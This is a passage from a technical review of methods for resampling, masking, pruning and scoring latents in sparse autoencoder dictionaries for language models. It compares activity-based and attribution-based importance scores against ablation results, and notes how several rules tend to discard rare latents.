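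The comparison with dictionaries has limits. Sokar and colleagues estimated most of their scores from batches of 64 inputs and found about the same share of dormant neurons with batches of 32 to 1,024, but 64 inputs would make almost every latent in a large dictionary look dead. The causes also differ, because a dictionary usually trains on activations from a fixed model, while Sokar and colleagues concluded that the constantly changing targets of reinforcement learning are a major cause of dormancy. When they trained an image classifier, the number of dormant neurons fell if the labels were fixed but rose if they kept shuffling the labels.

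Continual backpropagation, which Dohare, Mahmood and Sutton proposed in 2021, resets the neurons with the lowest utility, a running score that combines a neuron's activation with the size of its outgoing weights. Sokar and colleagues compared this score with their own on the same recycling schedule, and it performed similarly or worse. The two scores would be almost equivalent in a dictionary, since all decoder directions have the same length and only the average activation would distinguish one latent from another.

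In *Measure gradients, not activations!*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that activation is the wrong thing to measure, because a neuron with low activation may still be learning and an active one may have stopped. Their score, GraMa, has the same form as ReDo's but replaces the activation with the size of the loss gradient at the neuron. They prove that the two criteria agree on completely inactive neurons in plain ReLU networks, because such neurons get no gradient. In a plain ReLU network trained on a growing number of image classes, resetting neurons by either score gave similar improvements.

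The criteria disagreed on more complex networks. In an agent learning to control a simulated walking dog, ReDo reset many neurons that were quiet but had large gradients, and missed neurons that had stopped learning. Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute this to three parts of the network's design:

- Several branches feed into one activation, which hides what each branch contributes.
- Normalisation layers rescale activations.
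- With some activation functions, a value near zero does not mean that a neuron is inactive.

These mistakes reduced performance. Resetting by gradient improved the complex agent, but ReDo did not. On a network twice as deep, ReDo made performance worse. When Liu, Wu and colleagues replaced ReLU with two other activation functions in a simpler agent, ReDo sometimes did worse than never resetting.

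In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an activation rule would mistakenly reset neurons that were still receiving substantial gradients. They trained a shared network to control several drones that provide emergency communications, with demands that changed during the task. In three of four layers, more neurons had low activations than low gradients. From these counts, they calculated that such neurons made up at least 50–90% of those the rule would reset in one layer. The minimums for the other two layers were 55–75% and 25–45%.

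These figures depend heavily on the thresholds. Qiu and colleagues counted a neuron as dormant if its activation was below half the layer's average, a much looser threshold than ReDo's usual tenth, but counted its gradient as low only if it was below 8% of the average. Many ordinary neurons could meet the first condition but not the second. Their method resets only neurons that meet both, and it improved returns by 24.9% over an agent that never reset neurons. That comparison alone does not show how much of the gain came from considering gradients.

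They also found that the data affected which neurons looked dormant. The drones shared one network, but 5–18% of neurons in the layers that choose actions were dormant on some drones' observations and not on others'. A latent could also look dead on web text but fire often on conversations with a model.

Gradient size would not solve the problem for latents. A latent that never fires gets no ordinary encoder or decoder gradient, so GraMa would also score it as inactive, whatever the cause. One that fires once in a million tokens gets gradients only on those tokens, so its score would be tiny when averaged over all tokens. The gradient's direction when the latent fires could be more informative. Anthropic's account predicts that gradients consistently push latents in the ultralow density cluster towards not firing. This should not happen to a latent that has learned a useful rare feature.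 Estimating the direction would again require enough text in which the latent fires.

### Do high-loss inputs reveal missing features?

After resampling selects the latents to replace, it initializes the new ones from poorly reconstructed vectors, on the assumption that a large error indicates a missing feature. RigL makes a similar assumption when it regrows the connections with the largest gradients. But a large error can also come from something that no latent could usefully learn.

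*When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested this problem in image classification, using methods that speed up training by favouring examples with high loss. One of them, Selective Backprop, is more likely to train on an example the higher its loss ranks among recent losses. The researchers corrupted some CIFAR-10 training images by giving them random labels, shuffling their pixels or replacing them with random noise. The table shows the error on clean test images.

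| Training images | Ordinary training | Half of examples selected | A third selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intact | 4.28% | 4.26% | 4.39% |
| 50% with random labels | 13.27% | 14.66% | 33.73% |
| 50% with shuffled pixels | 6.88% | 7.71% | 9.95% |
| 50% replaced by noise | 6.72% | 8.47% | 17.92% |

On intact data, the selective method reached good accuracy with half or a third of the usual computation and lost hardly any final accuracy. On ruined data, it chose ruined images more often than intact ones, and stricter selection did more harm. A second method, which samples examples in proportion to their loss, did much less damage. Hu and colleagues believe this is because it switches off when the predicted benefit is zero, which also meant it saved almost no computation.

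Selecting the examples with the highest loss can pick mostly noisy ones, even when only a small share of the data is noisy. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) reports that when 10% of the examples in three image datasets were given random labels, the highest-loss examples were overwhelmingly mislabelled. Training on them worked much worse than training on a random sample.

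Activation vectors may contain noise, even though they have no labels that could be wrong. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error appears to level off above zero as dictionaries grow, and suggested that unstructured noise in the activations could explain this. A vector with a lot of this noise would have a high loss no matter how good the dictionary was.

Vector length can also bias the selection. If one vector is three times as long as another and the dictionary reconstructs both with the same relative error, the longer vector's squared error is nine times as large. Resampling squares the loss again, so the longer vector is 81 times as likely to become a seed. Gao and colleagues scale all inputs to length 1 before training, which would remove this bias.

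Seeding from high-loss inputs is also unlikely to find very rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens has only a 56% chance of appearing in a sample of 819,200 vectors. Suppose it appears once, and its absence from the dictionary makes the loss on that vector five times the typical loss. The vector is then 25 times as likely to be chosen as a typical one, but the sample contains more than 800,000 others. If 1,000 latents need replacing, the chance that any of them starts from this vector is about 3%. A missing feature that occurs on one token in a thousand and has the same effect on the loss would supply about 24 of the 1,000 seeds. Resampling therefore favours features that are common or that cause very large errors, just as importance for reconstruction does.

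A poor seed does less harm than the training methods Hu and colleagues studied, which kept selecting bad examples throughout training. Resampling uses high-loss vectors only as starting points and then continues with ordinary data. A latent that starts from noise may move towards something useful or die again, so the main loss is a wasted latent. The loss is greater if the latent it replaced had been slowly learning a rare feature.

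To separate useful examples from noise, Hu and colleagues selected examples by the network's uncertainty about its prediction instead of by loss. When half of the labels were random, the network reached its target accuracy with half the usual computation. The method did slightly worse than selecting by loss when half of the images were replaced by noise.

*Prioritized training on points that are learnable* proposes scoring training examples by reducible loss, which is the current model's loss minus the loss of a reference model trained on other data. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so it gets a low score. But *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) tested a score of this type in a different sampling method and found that it did worse than uniform sampling, even on clean data. The sampler often concentrated on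 a few high-scoring examples, which the network then memorised. This result does not apply to the original method, which chooses the top-scoring examples from each large batch.

Engineers could adapt reducible loss to resampling by comparing each vector's reconstruction error under the current dictionary with its error under a larger one trained on different text. If the larger dictionary reconstructs the vector well, the missing part is learnable and the vector is a good seed. If both reconstruct it badly, the vector may be noise or may contain a rare feature that neither has learned, so the comparison would be least reliable for such features.

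More data could help separate these last two cases, as it did for D'souza and colleagues with unusual and mislabelled images. Engineers could collect more text resembling the passage behind a high-loss vector, train the new latent on some of it, and check whether the latent reconstructs the held-out passages. A real feature should recur in those passages, unlike noise specific to the original vector.

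## Masking latents and selecting a subset to keep

Resampling replaces a latent with a new one, whereas masking keeps the latent but excludes it from some computation. Researchers use "masking" for operations with very different consequences. Some masks last for only one input, and one recent method masks words in the training text instead of latents. Permanently dropping latents is the closest parallel to pruning, and a rule for choosing which to drop can reject those that fire too rarely or too often.

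### Masks that last for one input or batch

TopK chooses a new mask for every token. *LaPrune* does the same, but during training it uses mask values between zero and one, so that latents just outside the top $k$ still get a useful gradient. For $n$ latents with mask values $p_i$, the method fixes both a budget $k$ and a hardness $\gamma$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = k, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2 = \big(a + (1-a)\gamma\big)\,k, \qquad a = \frac{k}{n}$$

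At $\gamma = 0$ every latent has the same mask value. With 4,096 latents and a budget of 32, this mask multiplies every activation by 0.0078. Raising $\gamma$ hardens the mask and concentrates the budget on the latents with the highest scores, until at $\gamma = 1$ the mask is the ordinary top $k$.

On activations from a small image network, dictionaries trained with $\gamma = 0.9$ left 35% of the variance unexplained, and a classifier that read their latents labelled 57.2% of images correctly. Dictionaries trained with a hard mask reconstructed the activations worse than predicting their mean would, and the classifier labelled 46.9% of images correctly. Training did not include AuxK or any other loss term for dead latents, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of $\gamma = 0.9$ over a well-trained TopK dictionary.

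A second experiment was closer to permanent selection because it learned one score per feature and applied the same mask to every input. The artificial data had 200 input features, ten of which helped to predict the label. A mask that hardened gradually during training recovered those ten with an F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.375 for a hard mask trained with approximate gradients. Engineers could learn a fixed mask over latents in the same way, but which latents it kept would depend on the loss. If the loss were average reconstruction error, the mask would keep mostly common latents.

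Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mask to save computation in *SAE++*. They train a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first, so that latents for trucks and jeeps can share a higher-level entry for vehicles. At each training step, the second dictionary's loss includes only the first-level latents that fired in the current batch. They describe this as masking dead latents, but the mask removes no latents from the first dictionary, and the loss includes a masked latent again as soon as it fires.

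Even this mask can favour common latents. With a batch of 4,096 activation vectors, a latent that fires on one vector in a thousand would take part in about 98% of the steps, while one that fires on one in a million would take part in 0.4%. The higher-level entries would therefore be trained mostly on the directions of common latents.

### Masking words to reduce absorption

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) mask the text rather than the latents. They replace a random 30% of the tokens with an ellipsis before the language model reads them, then train the dictionary on the resulting activations. They aim to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a general one should also cover. Absorption depends on features occurring together, and replacing tokens at random disrupts this.

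The usual test for absorption uses the first letters of words. As Gupte and colleagues describe it, researchers train a classifier on the activations to recognise, for example, words that start with S, and find the main latents for that letter. They then look for S words that the classifier recognises but the main latents don't fire on. If another latent fires on such a word and points in a similar direction to the classifier, that latent has absorbed the feature.

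Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained Matryoshka dictionaries of 4,096 latents on 500 million tokens. The table shows the dictionaries' absorption scores, and a higher score means less absorption.

| Active latents per token | Pythia-160M, ordinary text | Pythia-160M, masked text | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary text | Gemma-2-2B, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
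| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most when few latents could fire, which is also when absorption was worst. On Gemma, it made absorption slightly worse at 80 and 160 active latents. The results don't include the spread across seeds, and the 1.6-point loss at 80 latents is about as large as several of the gains, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Masking half of the tokens instead of 30% raised the Pythia score at 20 active latents to 89.6, but lowered the variance explained from 71.3% to 69.5%.

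Dropping latents would be safer with less absorption, because a specific latent would less often be the only sign of a general feature. But the first-letter test covers only one simple kind of feature, so it cannot show whether a latent for deception has similar gaps.

### Distilling a core of latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the fullest example of choosing latents by importance. Dictionaries trained separately tend to learn different latents, so Martin-Linares and Ling wanted a small core of latents that they could reuse in new dictionaries. They started from a published Matryoshka dictionary with about 65,000 latents for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The smallest of its nested dictionaries has to reconstruct each activation using only its own latents, so those latents have to capture broad features.

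After training a dictionary, they score the latents in the current core and in this first group. Let $a_{u,j}$ be the activation of latent $j$ on token $u$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ its direction with length 1, and $\mathbf{g}_u$ the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation vector. The latent's attribution on that token is

$$G_{u,j} = \big|\,a_{u,j}\,(\mathbf{g}_u \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\,\big|$$

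This is the absolute value of Mozer and Smolensky's gate slope, applied to a latent on one token.

They then combine the values from all sampled tokens by taking a high quantile, for which they give 0.99 as an example:

$$A_j = \text{Quantile}_{0.99}\big(\{G_{u,j}\}_u\big)$$

For a latent with 100,000 sampled values, this is roughly the thousandth largest. They prefer it to the average because attributions are mostly small, with a few very large ones, and to the maximum because a single outlier could determine that.

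Finally, they sort the latents by $A_j$ and keep the smallest set whose scores add up to at least 90% of the total. If five latents scored 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three would total 9 out of 10 and form the new core. Although the scores come from the next-token loss, they chose 90% because reconstruction was then nearly as good as with every candidate kept.

For each new cycle, Martin-Linares and Ling start a new dictionary, copy the selected latents' encoder vectors into it and freeze them. This fixes the direction that each selected latent responds to. They reinitialize everything else, including the selected latents' decoder directions and encoder offsets, so a selected latent may fire at a different rate in the next cycle or contribute something different to the reconstruction. During these cycles, core latents can fire freely, while the others are limited to an average of 320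 active latents per token.

They ran seven cycles on 500 million tokens and defined the final core as the 197 latents selected after both the sixth and seventh cycles. When they tested different numbers of places over four cycles, few latents carried over with 20 to 80 places, many carried over with 160 or 320, and training broke down with 640.

Selection in two consecutive cycles is weaker evidence of importance than it may seem. A latent first selected after the sixth cycle can enter the final core if it is selected again after the seventh. By then it has an advantage over new latents, because it keeps its encoder vector and doesn't have to compete for a place. It can therefore fire on more tokens, which makes a high quantile easier to reach. A stricter test would be to train new dictionaries without a frozen core and check whether the same latents reappear.

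### How the quantile excludes rare latents

The quantile also acts as a cut-off on firing rate. A latent's attribution is zero on every token where it doesn't fire. If it fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, more than 99% of its values are zero, so its 0.99 quantile is zero too, however strong its effect when it does fire. For a latent with firing rate $p_j$ and any quantile $q$,

$$p_j < 1 - q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_j = 0$$

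The pseudocode for the selection step supports this reading. It takes the quantile over all sampled tokens, not only those on which the latent fires. A latent with a score of zero also can't enter the core at any coverage target, because the core is the smallest set that reaches the target and a zero score adds nothing to coverage. Martin-Linares and Ling do not mention this consequence. It is an inference from their pseudocode and their example quantile of 0.99, and a different quantile would move the cut-off.

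Suppose one latent fires on 2% of tokens with an attribution of 0.001 each time, and another fires on 0.9% of tokens with an attribution of 10. The second latent's average attribution over all tokens is 0.09, which is 4,500 times the first's 0.00002. Yet the 0.99 quantile gives the first latent a score of 0.001 and the second a score of zero. An average would reduce a rare latent's score in proportion to its firing rate, but the quantile excludes the latent entirely.

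Many latents fall below this cut-off. If 320 of about 65,000 latents fire on each token, the average firing rate is about 0.5%. The typical latents that Bricken and colleagues described fire on at most one token in a thousand, so they would all score zero.

The choice of candidates already excludes many rare latents. According to the notes for *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a public release of similar dictionaries, the most frequent concepts should be in the earliest latents. Martin-Linares and Ling score only the core and the first group, so a rare feature is unlikely to have a candidate latent. This may be reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted broad latents to reuse and each new dictionary can still learn rare ones among its other latents. But using the same rule to decide which latents to keep for oversight would discard nearly all the rare ones.

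Two changes would reduce the rule's bias against rare latents. Engineers could score every latent and take the quantile only over tokens on which it fires, much as REAP scores an expert only on the tokens where it is active. Estimating a 0.99 quantile takes at least 100 firings, so a latent that fires once per million tokens would require about 100 million tokens of text. Engineers could also sample tokens from text in which the features of interest are common, so that more of the latents for those features pass the 1% cut-off.

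### Testing the distilled core

To check that the core was useful, Martin-Linares and Ling trained one dictionary with the distilled encoder vectors frozen and another with the same number of frozen random vectors. The random latents gradually fell out of use until almost none fired, while the distilled core stayed in use throughout training. They conclude that selecting latents by attribution is essential for a core that stays useful.

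The control supports only a weaker conclusion, that trained encoder vectors are more useful than random ones. A core of 197 trained latents chosen by another rule might have done equally well. A version of the shuffling test could check this by freezing the encoder vectors of 197 latents drawn at random from the same candidates, with similar firing rates.

Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new dictionaries around the distilled core, with limits of 20 to 640 active latents, and compared them with ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries. The new dictionaries matched or beat the ordinary ones on several measures, particularly absorption and causal editing, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the strictest limits.

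In these comparisons, the core latents did not count towards the limit on active latents, so the new dictionaries could have up to 197 extra. But the results followed a similar pattern when the core latents were selected under the same limit as the others, so the extra activity cannot fully explain either the gains or the drop in interpretability. The core also makes up only 0.3% of the dictionary, so if the interpretability test sampled latents evenly, most of the drop must have come from the other latents, which the dictionary learned around the frozen core. In that case, keeping a useful subset can make the rest of the dictionary harder to interpret.

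A selection rule can also be designed to avoid duplicates. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) needed starting values for dictionaries that cover several layers at once. They first took the earliest latents from each layer's Matryoshka dictionary, but many of these represented nearly the same concept. They then went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latent in every later layer. This improved coverage, although the early latents they took still tend to be the common ones.

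### Pruning the connections of an existing dictionary

Gupte and colleagues asked whether a pruned language model needs a new dictionary. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma-2-2B, then compared a newly trained dictionary with the original model's existing one. They also pruned 25% or 50% of the existing dictionary's weights. The table shows results for a middle layer, with causal editing results averaged over six kinds of fact.

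| | Existing dictionary | 25% of its weights removed | 50% removed | Newly trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| Causal editing | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.682 | 0.673 |
| Active latents per token | 82 | 89 | 87 | 4,659 |

With a quarter of its weights pruned, the existing dictionary came close to the new one on variance explained and did better on the other two tests. Gupte and colleagues conclude that pruning an existing dictionary can replace training a new one, which takes a lot of compute.

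But the new dictionary was a poor standard for comparison. It had more than 50 times as many active latents per token as the others, and 81% of its latents fired on over a tenth of tokens. It was barely sparse, so its slightly better reconstruction is unsurprising. The existing dictionary also did about as well without any pruning. The results therefore support using the existing dictionary on the compressed model, but they don't show that pruning it helps.

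They also provide little evidence about dropping latents, since 99.9% of latents still fired at least once, the same share as before. A latent can lose many of its smaller weights and still respond to much the same inputs.

### Penalising latents that fire too often

Some dictionary builders also remove dense latents, which fire on more than about 10% of tokens and are often hard to describe. The sparsity penalty in a standard JumpReLU dictionary does not discourage them, because it depends only on the total number of active latents. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

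Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. If $f_i$ is the firing rate of latent $i$ and $f_0$ is the rate at which the extra term starts to dominate, the penalty has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0}\right)$$

With $f_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is six times as large as before for a latent that fires on half of all tokens, but only 1% larger for one that fires on a thousandth of them. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the modified penalty removed the dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. The rest of the distribution of firing rates hardly changed.

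Average interpretability showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but the new penalty generally improved the score when Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by its firing rate. They argue that an equal average can mislead, because a dictionary could contain thousands of clear latents for particular word pairs while a few dense latents that nobody understands account for most of the reconstruction. Weighting by firing rate therefore makes sense for explaining typical activations, but it would be a bad way to choose a dictionary for oversight, since a latent that fires on 10% of tokens would count 100,000 times as much as one that fires on one in a million.

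Smith and colleagues were unsure whether dense latents should be removed. Some might represent something meaningful that nobody has yet interpreted, and the penalty might only split one dense latent into several that are equally obscure. Such a split can lower the penalty. With $f_0 = 0.1$, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 3.0 for a latent that fires on half of all tokens, but totals 1.0 for five latents that each fire on a different fifth of those tokens. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the post that presented the penalty, added that such splitting could move a dictionary further from the model's own features even as its interpretability score rises.

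The penalty is now part of dictionaries that other researchers use. McDougall and colleagues applied a strong version to Gemma Scope 2 and eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They report that less frequent latents tend to be somewhat easier to interpret, but this finding does not show whether the dense latents had a function.

### What dense latents do

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the model. They trained a dictionary on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed everything along the directions of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the dense ones still appeared. So something in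 the model's activations must lead dictionaries to learn dense latents.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go either way. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measure this by comparing both the encoder and decoder vectors of each latent with those of every other latent:

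$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\big(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j\big)\,\cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

If both pairs of vectors point in nearly opposite directions, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A rule applied to each latent separately could remove one member of such a pair and keep the other. For example, if one latent fires on 12% of tokens and its partner on 8%, removing every latent that fires on more than 10% would remove only the first, and the dictionary would represent the quantity in only one direction.

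Some dense latents track information that is relevant almost everywhere. In early layers, many track a token's position within its sentence or paragraph. Others distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from function words. In one layer near the end of the model, 21 latents, a fifth of the dense ones, promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

The best causal evidence concerns the model's uncertainty about the next token. About 40% of the dense latents in the same late layer respond strongly to directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the information along several of these directions and measured the change in entropy, which is high when the model spreads its predictions over many tokens. Removing one direction changed entropy far more than removing randomly chosen latents, while removing other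 directions in the group made little difference. The large effect shrank when they held the model's final rescaling of activations fixed, which suggests that the model uses this direction to control its confidence in its predictions.

Another group of latents, in the middle layers, seems to change meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a second model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the second model failed to choose in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage and in 53–80% when they came from other passages. A standard interpretability test uses a single description of each latent for all texts, so it would probably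 give these latents low scores despite their effect on the output.

Some dense latents may still not be worth keeping. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of them, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. A single dense latent also may not match a single feature, because several latents that often fire together can reconstruct the same activations in many different ways. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that changing the training seed changes the individual latents but leaves the space they span much the same. An importance score for one dense latent could therefore change with the seed even if the model's use of that space did not. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest designing dictionaries that set aside capacity for such spaces. Engineers could then keep or drop a whole space based on how ablating it affects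 the model, instead of penalising each latent for how often it fires.

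## Whether activity and attribution predict a latent's causal effect

Nobody can ablate every latent in a large dictionary on every kind of text, so engineers rank latents by activity, meaning how often or how strongly they fire, or by attribution. Several groups have compared these scores with the effects of real interventions. Attribution predicts those effects much better than activity does, at least when researchers compute it for the same output and kind of text as the intervention.

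### Activity and attribution rank different latents

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of score on SQuAD, a reading test whose questions have short answers in an accompanying passage. It used only questions the model already answered correctly. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a chat model from Google, with a published dictionary of about 131,000 latents at layer 9.

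Their method, GradSAE, multiplies a latent's activation by the slope of the model's score for its own answer. If $F$ is that score and $z_{n,c}$ is the activation of latent $c$ on token $n$, the latent's influence over a prompt of $N$ tokens is

$$g_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_{n,c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_{n,c}}$$

This is the gate slope used to select the distilled core, except that it keeps its sign and is computed for the answer instead of the next-token loss. GradSAE ranks only latents with positive scores, which support the answer. The comparison method ranks latents by average activation alone, without the gradient. For each ranking, the researchers switched off the highest- or lowest-ranked latents on every token of the prompt and checked whether the model still gave exactly the right answer.

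| Model and layer | Latents off | Highest by activation | Highest by GradSAE | Lowest by activation | Lowest by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, layer 9 | 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemma, layer 9 | "half" | 53.4% | 30.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Gemma, layer 20 | "half" | 73.8% | 9.1% | 96.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma, layer 31 | "half" | 69.5% | 6.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
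| Llama 3 8B, layer 25 | "half" | 65.7% | 48.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% |

At layer 9, only 18% of the "half" of latents with the highest activation were also in the "half" with the highest GradSAE scores. "Half" is misleading here because it means half the number of latents active on the last token (about 51 of 103 at layer 9), while the rankings cover latents active anywhere in a passage of about 120 words. If both rankings had covered only the same 103 latents, the two lowest halves would have overlapped about as much as the two highest. The lowest halves overlapped by only 0.33%, so the rankings must have covered far more latents. The near-perfect accuracy in the last two columns therefore shows that the model can do without about 50 of its weakest latents, which is a much smaller claim than doing without half of them.

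GradSAE also had an advantage because its scores came from the same prompt and answer used in the test. Those scores may not carry over to other prompts. Between two questions about the same passage, the top sets of latents overlapped by 90% when ranked by activation but by only 50% when ranked by GradSAE. The experiment had no random or activity-matched control, so it supports GradSAE over average activation but doesn't show how much of the damage comes from removing strongly active latents in general.

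### What average activation leaves out

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derived an identity that explains part of this difference. Let $z$ be a latent's activation at one position in the prompt, and let $\Gamma$ be the slope of the output along the latent's direction at that position. Ablating the latent changes the output by about $-z\Gamma$ on each prompt. The average over prompts is the latent's attribution:

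$$\alpha = -\mathbb{E}[z\Gamma] = -\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] \;-\; \operatorname{cov}(z, \Gamma)$$

If the latent fires at several positions, the contributions from those positions add up. The first term combines average activation with average sensitivity. The covariance can have either sign, depending on whether the model is more or less sensitive to the latent's direction on prompts where the latent fires strongly.

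A simple case shows why the covariance matters for rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of prompts, always with activation $a$, and the slope is $\Gamma_{\text{on}}$ on those prompts and $\Gamma_{\text{off}}$ on the others. Then

$$\alpha = -pa\,\Gamma_{\text{on}}, \qquad -\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = -pa\,\big[p\,\Gamma_{\text{on}} + (1-p)\,\Gamma_{\text{off}}\big]$$

When $p$ is small, the bracket is close to $\Gamma_{\text{off}}$, so the first term mostly reflects the model's sensitivity on prompts where the latent is inactive, even though ablating the latent there changes nothing. With $p = 0.01$, $a = 10$, $\Gamma_{\text{on}} = 0.5$ and $\Gamma_{\text{off}} = -0.01$, the attribution is −0.05, while the first term is +0.0005, which has the wrong sign and a magnitude 100 times too small.

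Guo and colleagues report that the covariance was larger than the first term for a substantial share of the latents they selected. An easy fix is to multiply activation by gradient on each prompt before averaging, as GradSAE does on each token, because the average then includes the covariance.

Guo and colleagues also prove that statistics based only on activations and outputs, such as correlations, cannot in general determine the attribution. Two models could give the same outputs for every activation vector in the data and still give different outputs when an intervention moves the vector in a direction in which the data don't vary. The researchers analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, so the activations in each group varied in at most ten directions. A typical intervention fell almost entirely outside those directions.

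### Comparing predictions with interventions

Guo and colleagues tested attribution on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as recalling a country's capital, continuing a pattern and doing simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the answer. They compared attribution with a linear probe, which predicts the output from the activation vector's projection onto the latent's direction at the last token.

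When ablating a single latent changed the output, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted practically no effect for about a third of the selected latents that had an attribution. Almost none of these latents fired at the last token, which is the only one the probe reads.

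The choice of score also affected which latents looked most important. The researchers first picked candidates with FDFI, a statistical importance measure that uses activations and outputs but no gradients. They then steered the models by adding each candidate's direction, scaled to the latent's highest observed activation, to the activation vector. Attribution ranked the candidate with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with three for FDFI and one for the probe.

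They also chose sets of up to ten latents per task and ablated them on new prompts. For every model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe. The attribution sets also had larger average effects than the FDFI sets on three of the four models, but smaller ones on Gemma-2-2B.

In one example, which the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, the prompt for Gemma-2-9B was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating FDFI's top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating its 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 34.9% to 40.3%, despite changing the activation vector only a quarter as much.

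Because attribution is a slope, it becomes less accurate as the intervention gets larger. When the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest activation, most predictions were off by more than half. This matters more for steering than for ablation, which never moves the vector further than the latent's own activation.

### Ablations with matched controls

Ablating a latent that fires strongly changes the activation vector a lot, which could harm the model whatever the latent represents. To test whether the harm comes from the size of the change or from losing what the latent represents, researchers can compare it with the harm from ablating other latents that fire about as often and as strongly.

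Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied in-context learning, in which a model follows a pattern given in its prompt. They gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks: copying the word that had followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt, labelling lists by trigger words, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating words. For each task, they selected the latents that fired at the last token on at least 90% of examples and did so consistently across groups of similar prompts. This gave between 4 and 78 latents from dictionaries of about 65,000.

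They then ablated all the selected latents for a task together, adding back the dictionary's reconstruction error so that it could not affect the result. As controls, they ablated 20 same-sized sets of other latents with similar firing frequencies and average activations. The table shows accuracy after ablating the selected latents, followed by the average for the controls. They used only examples that the intact model answered correctly.

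| Task | ReLU dictionary | TopK dictionary | Matryoshka dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Labelling | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Made-up rules | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

Ablating the selected latents caused drops of 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, larger than the average control drop in all 12 cases. The researchers had selected these latents only by when they fired, so activity was a useful guide here. The controls had similar overall frequency and strength, but the selected latents fired consistently throughout one task. If the researchers measured frequency on the same examples, the match can only be approximate, because the selection had already taken every latent that met the 90% criteria. The result also doesn't show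 that each selected latent matters, because the researchers ablated them together.

The importance of these latents also depends on the task. Hoang and colleagues used a learned mask to find thousands of latents involved in recalling which country a city is in, and none of the in-context learning latents were among them.

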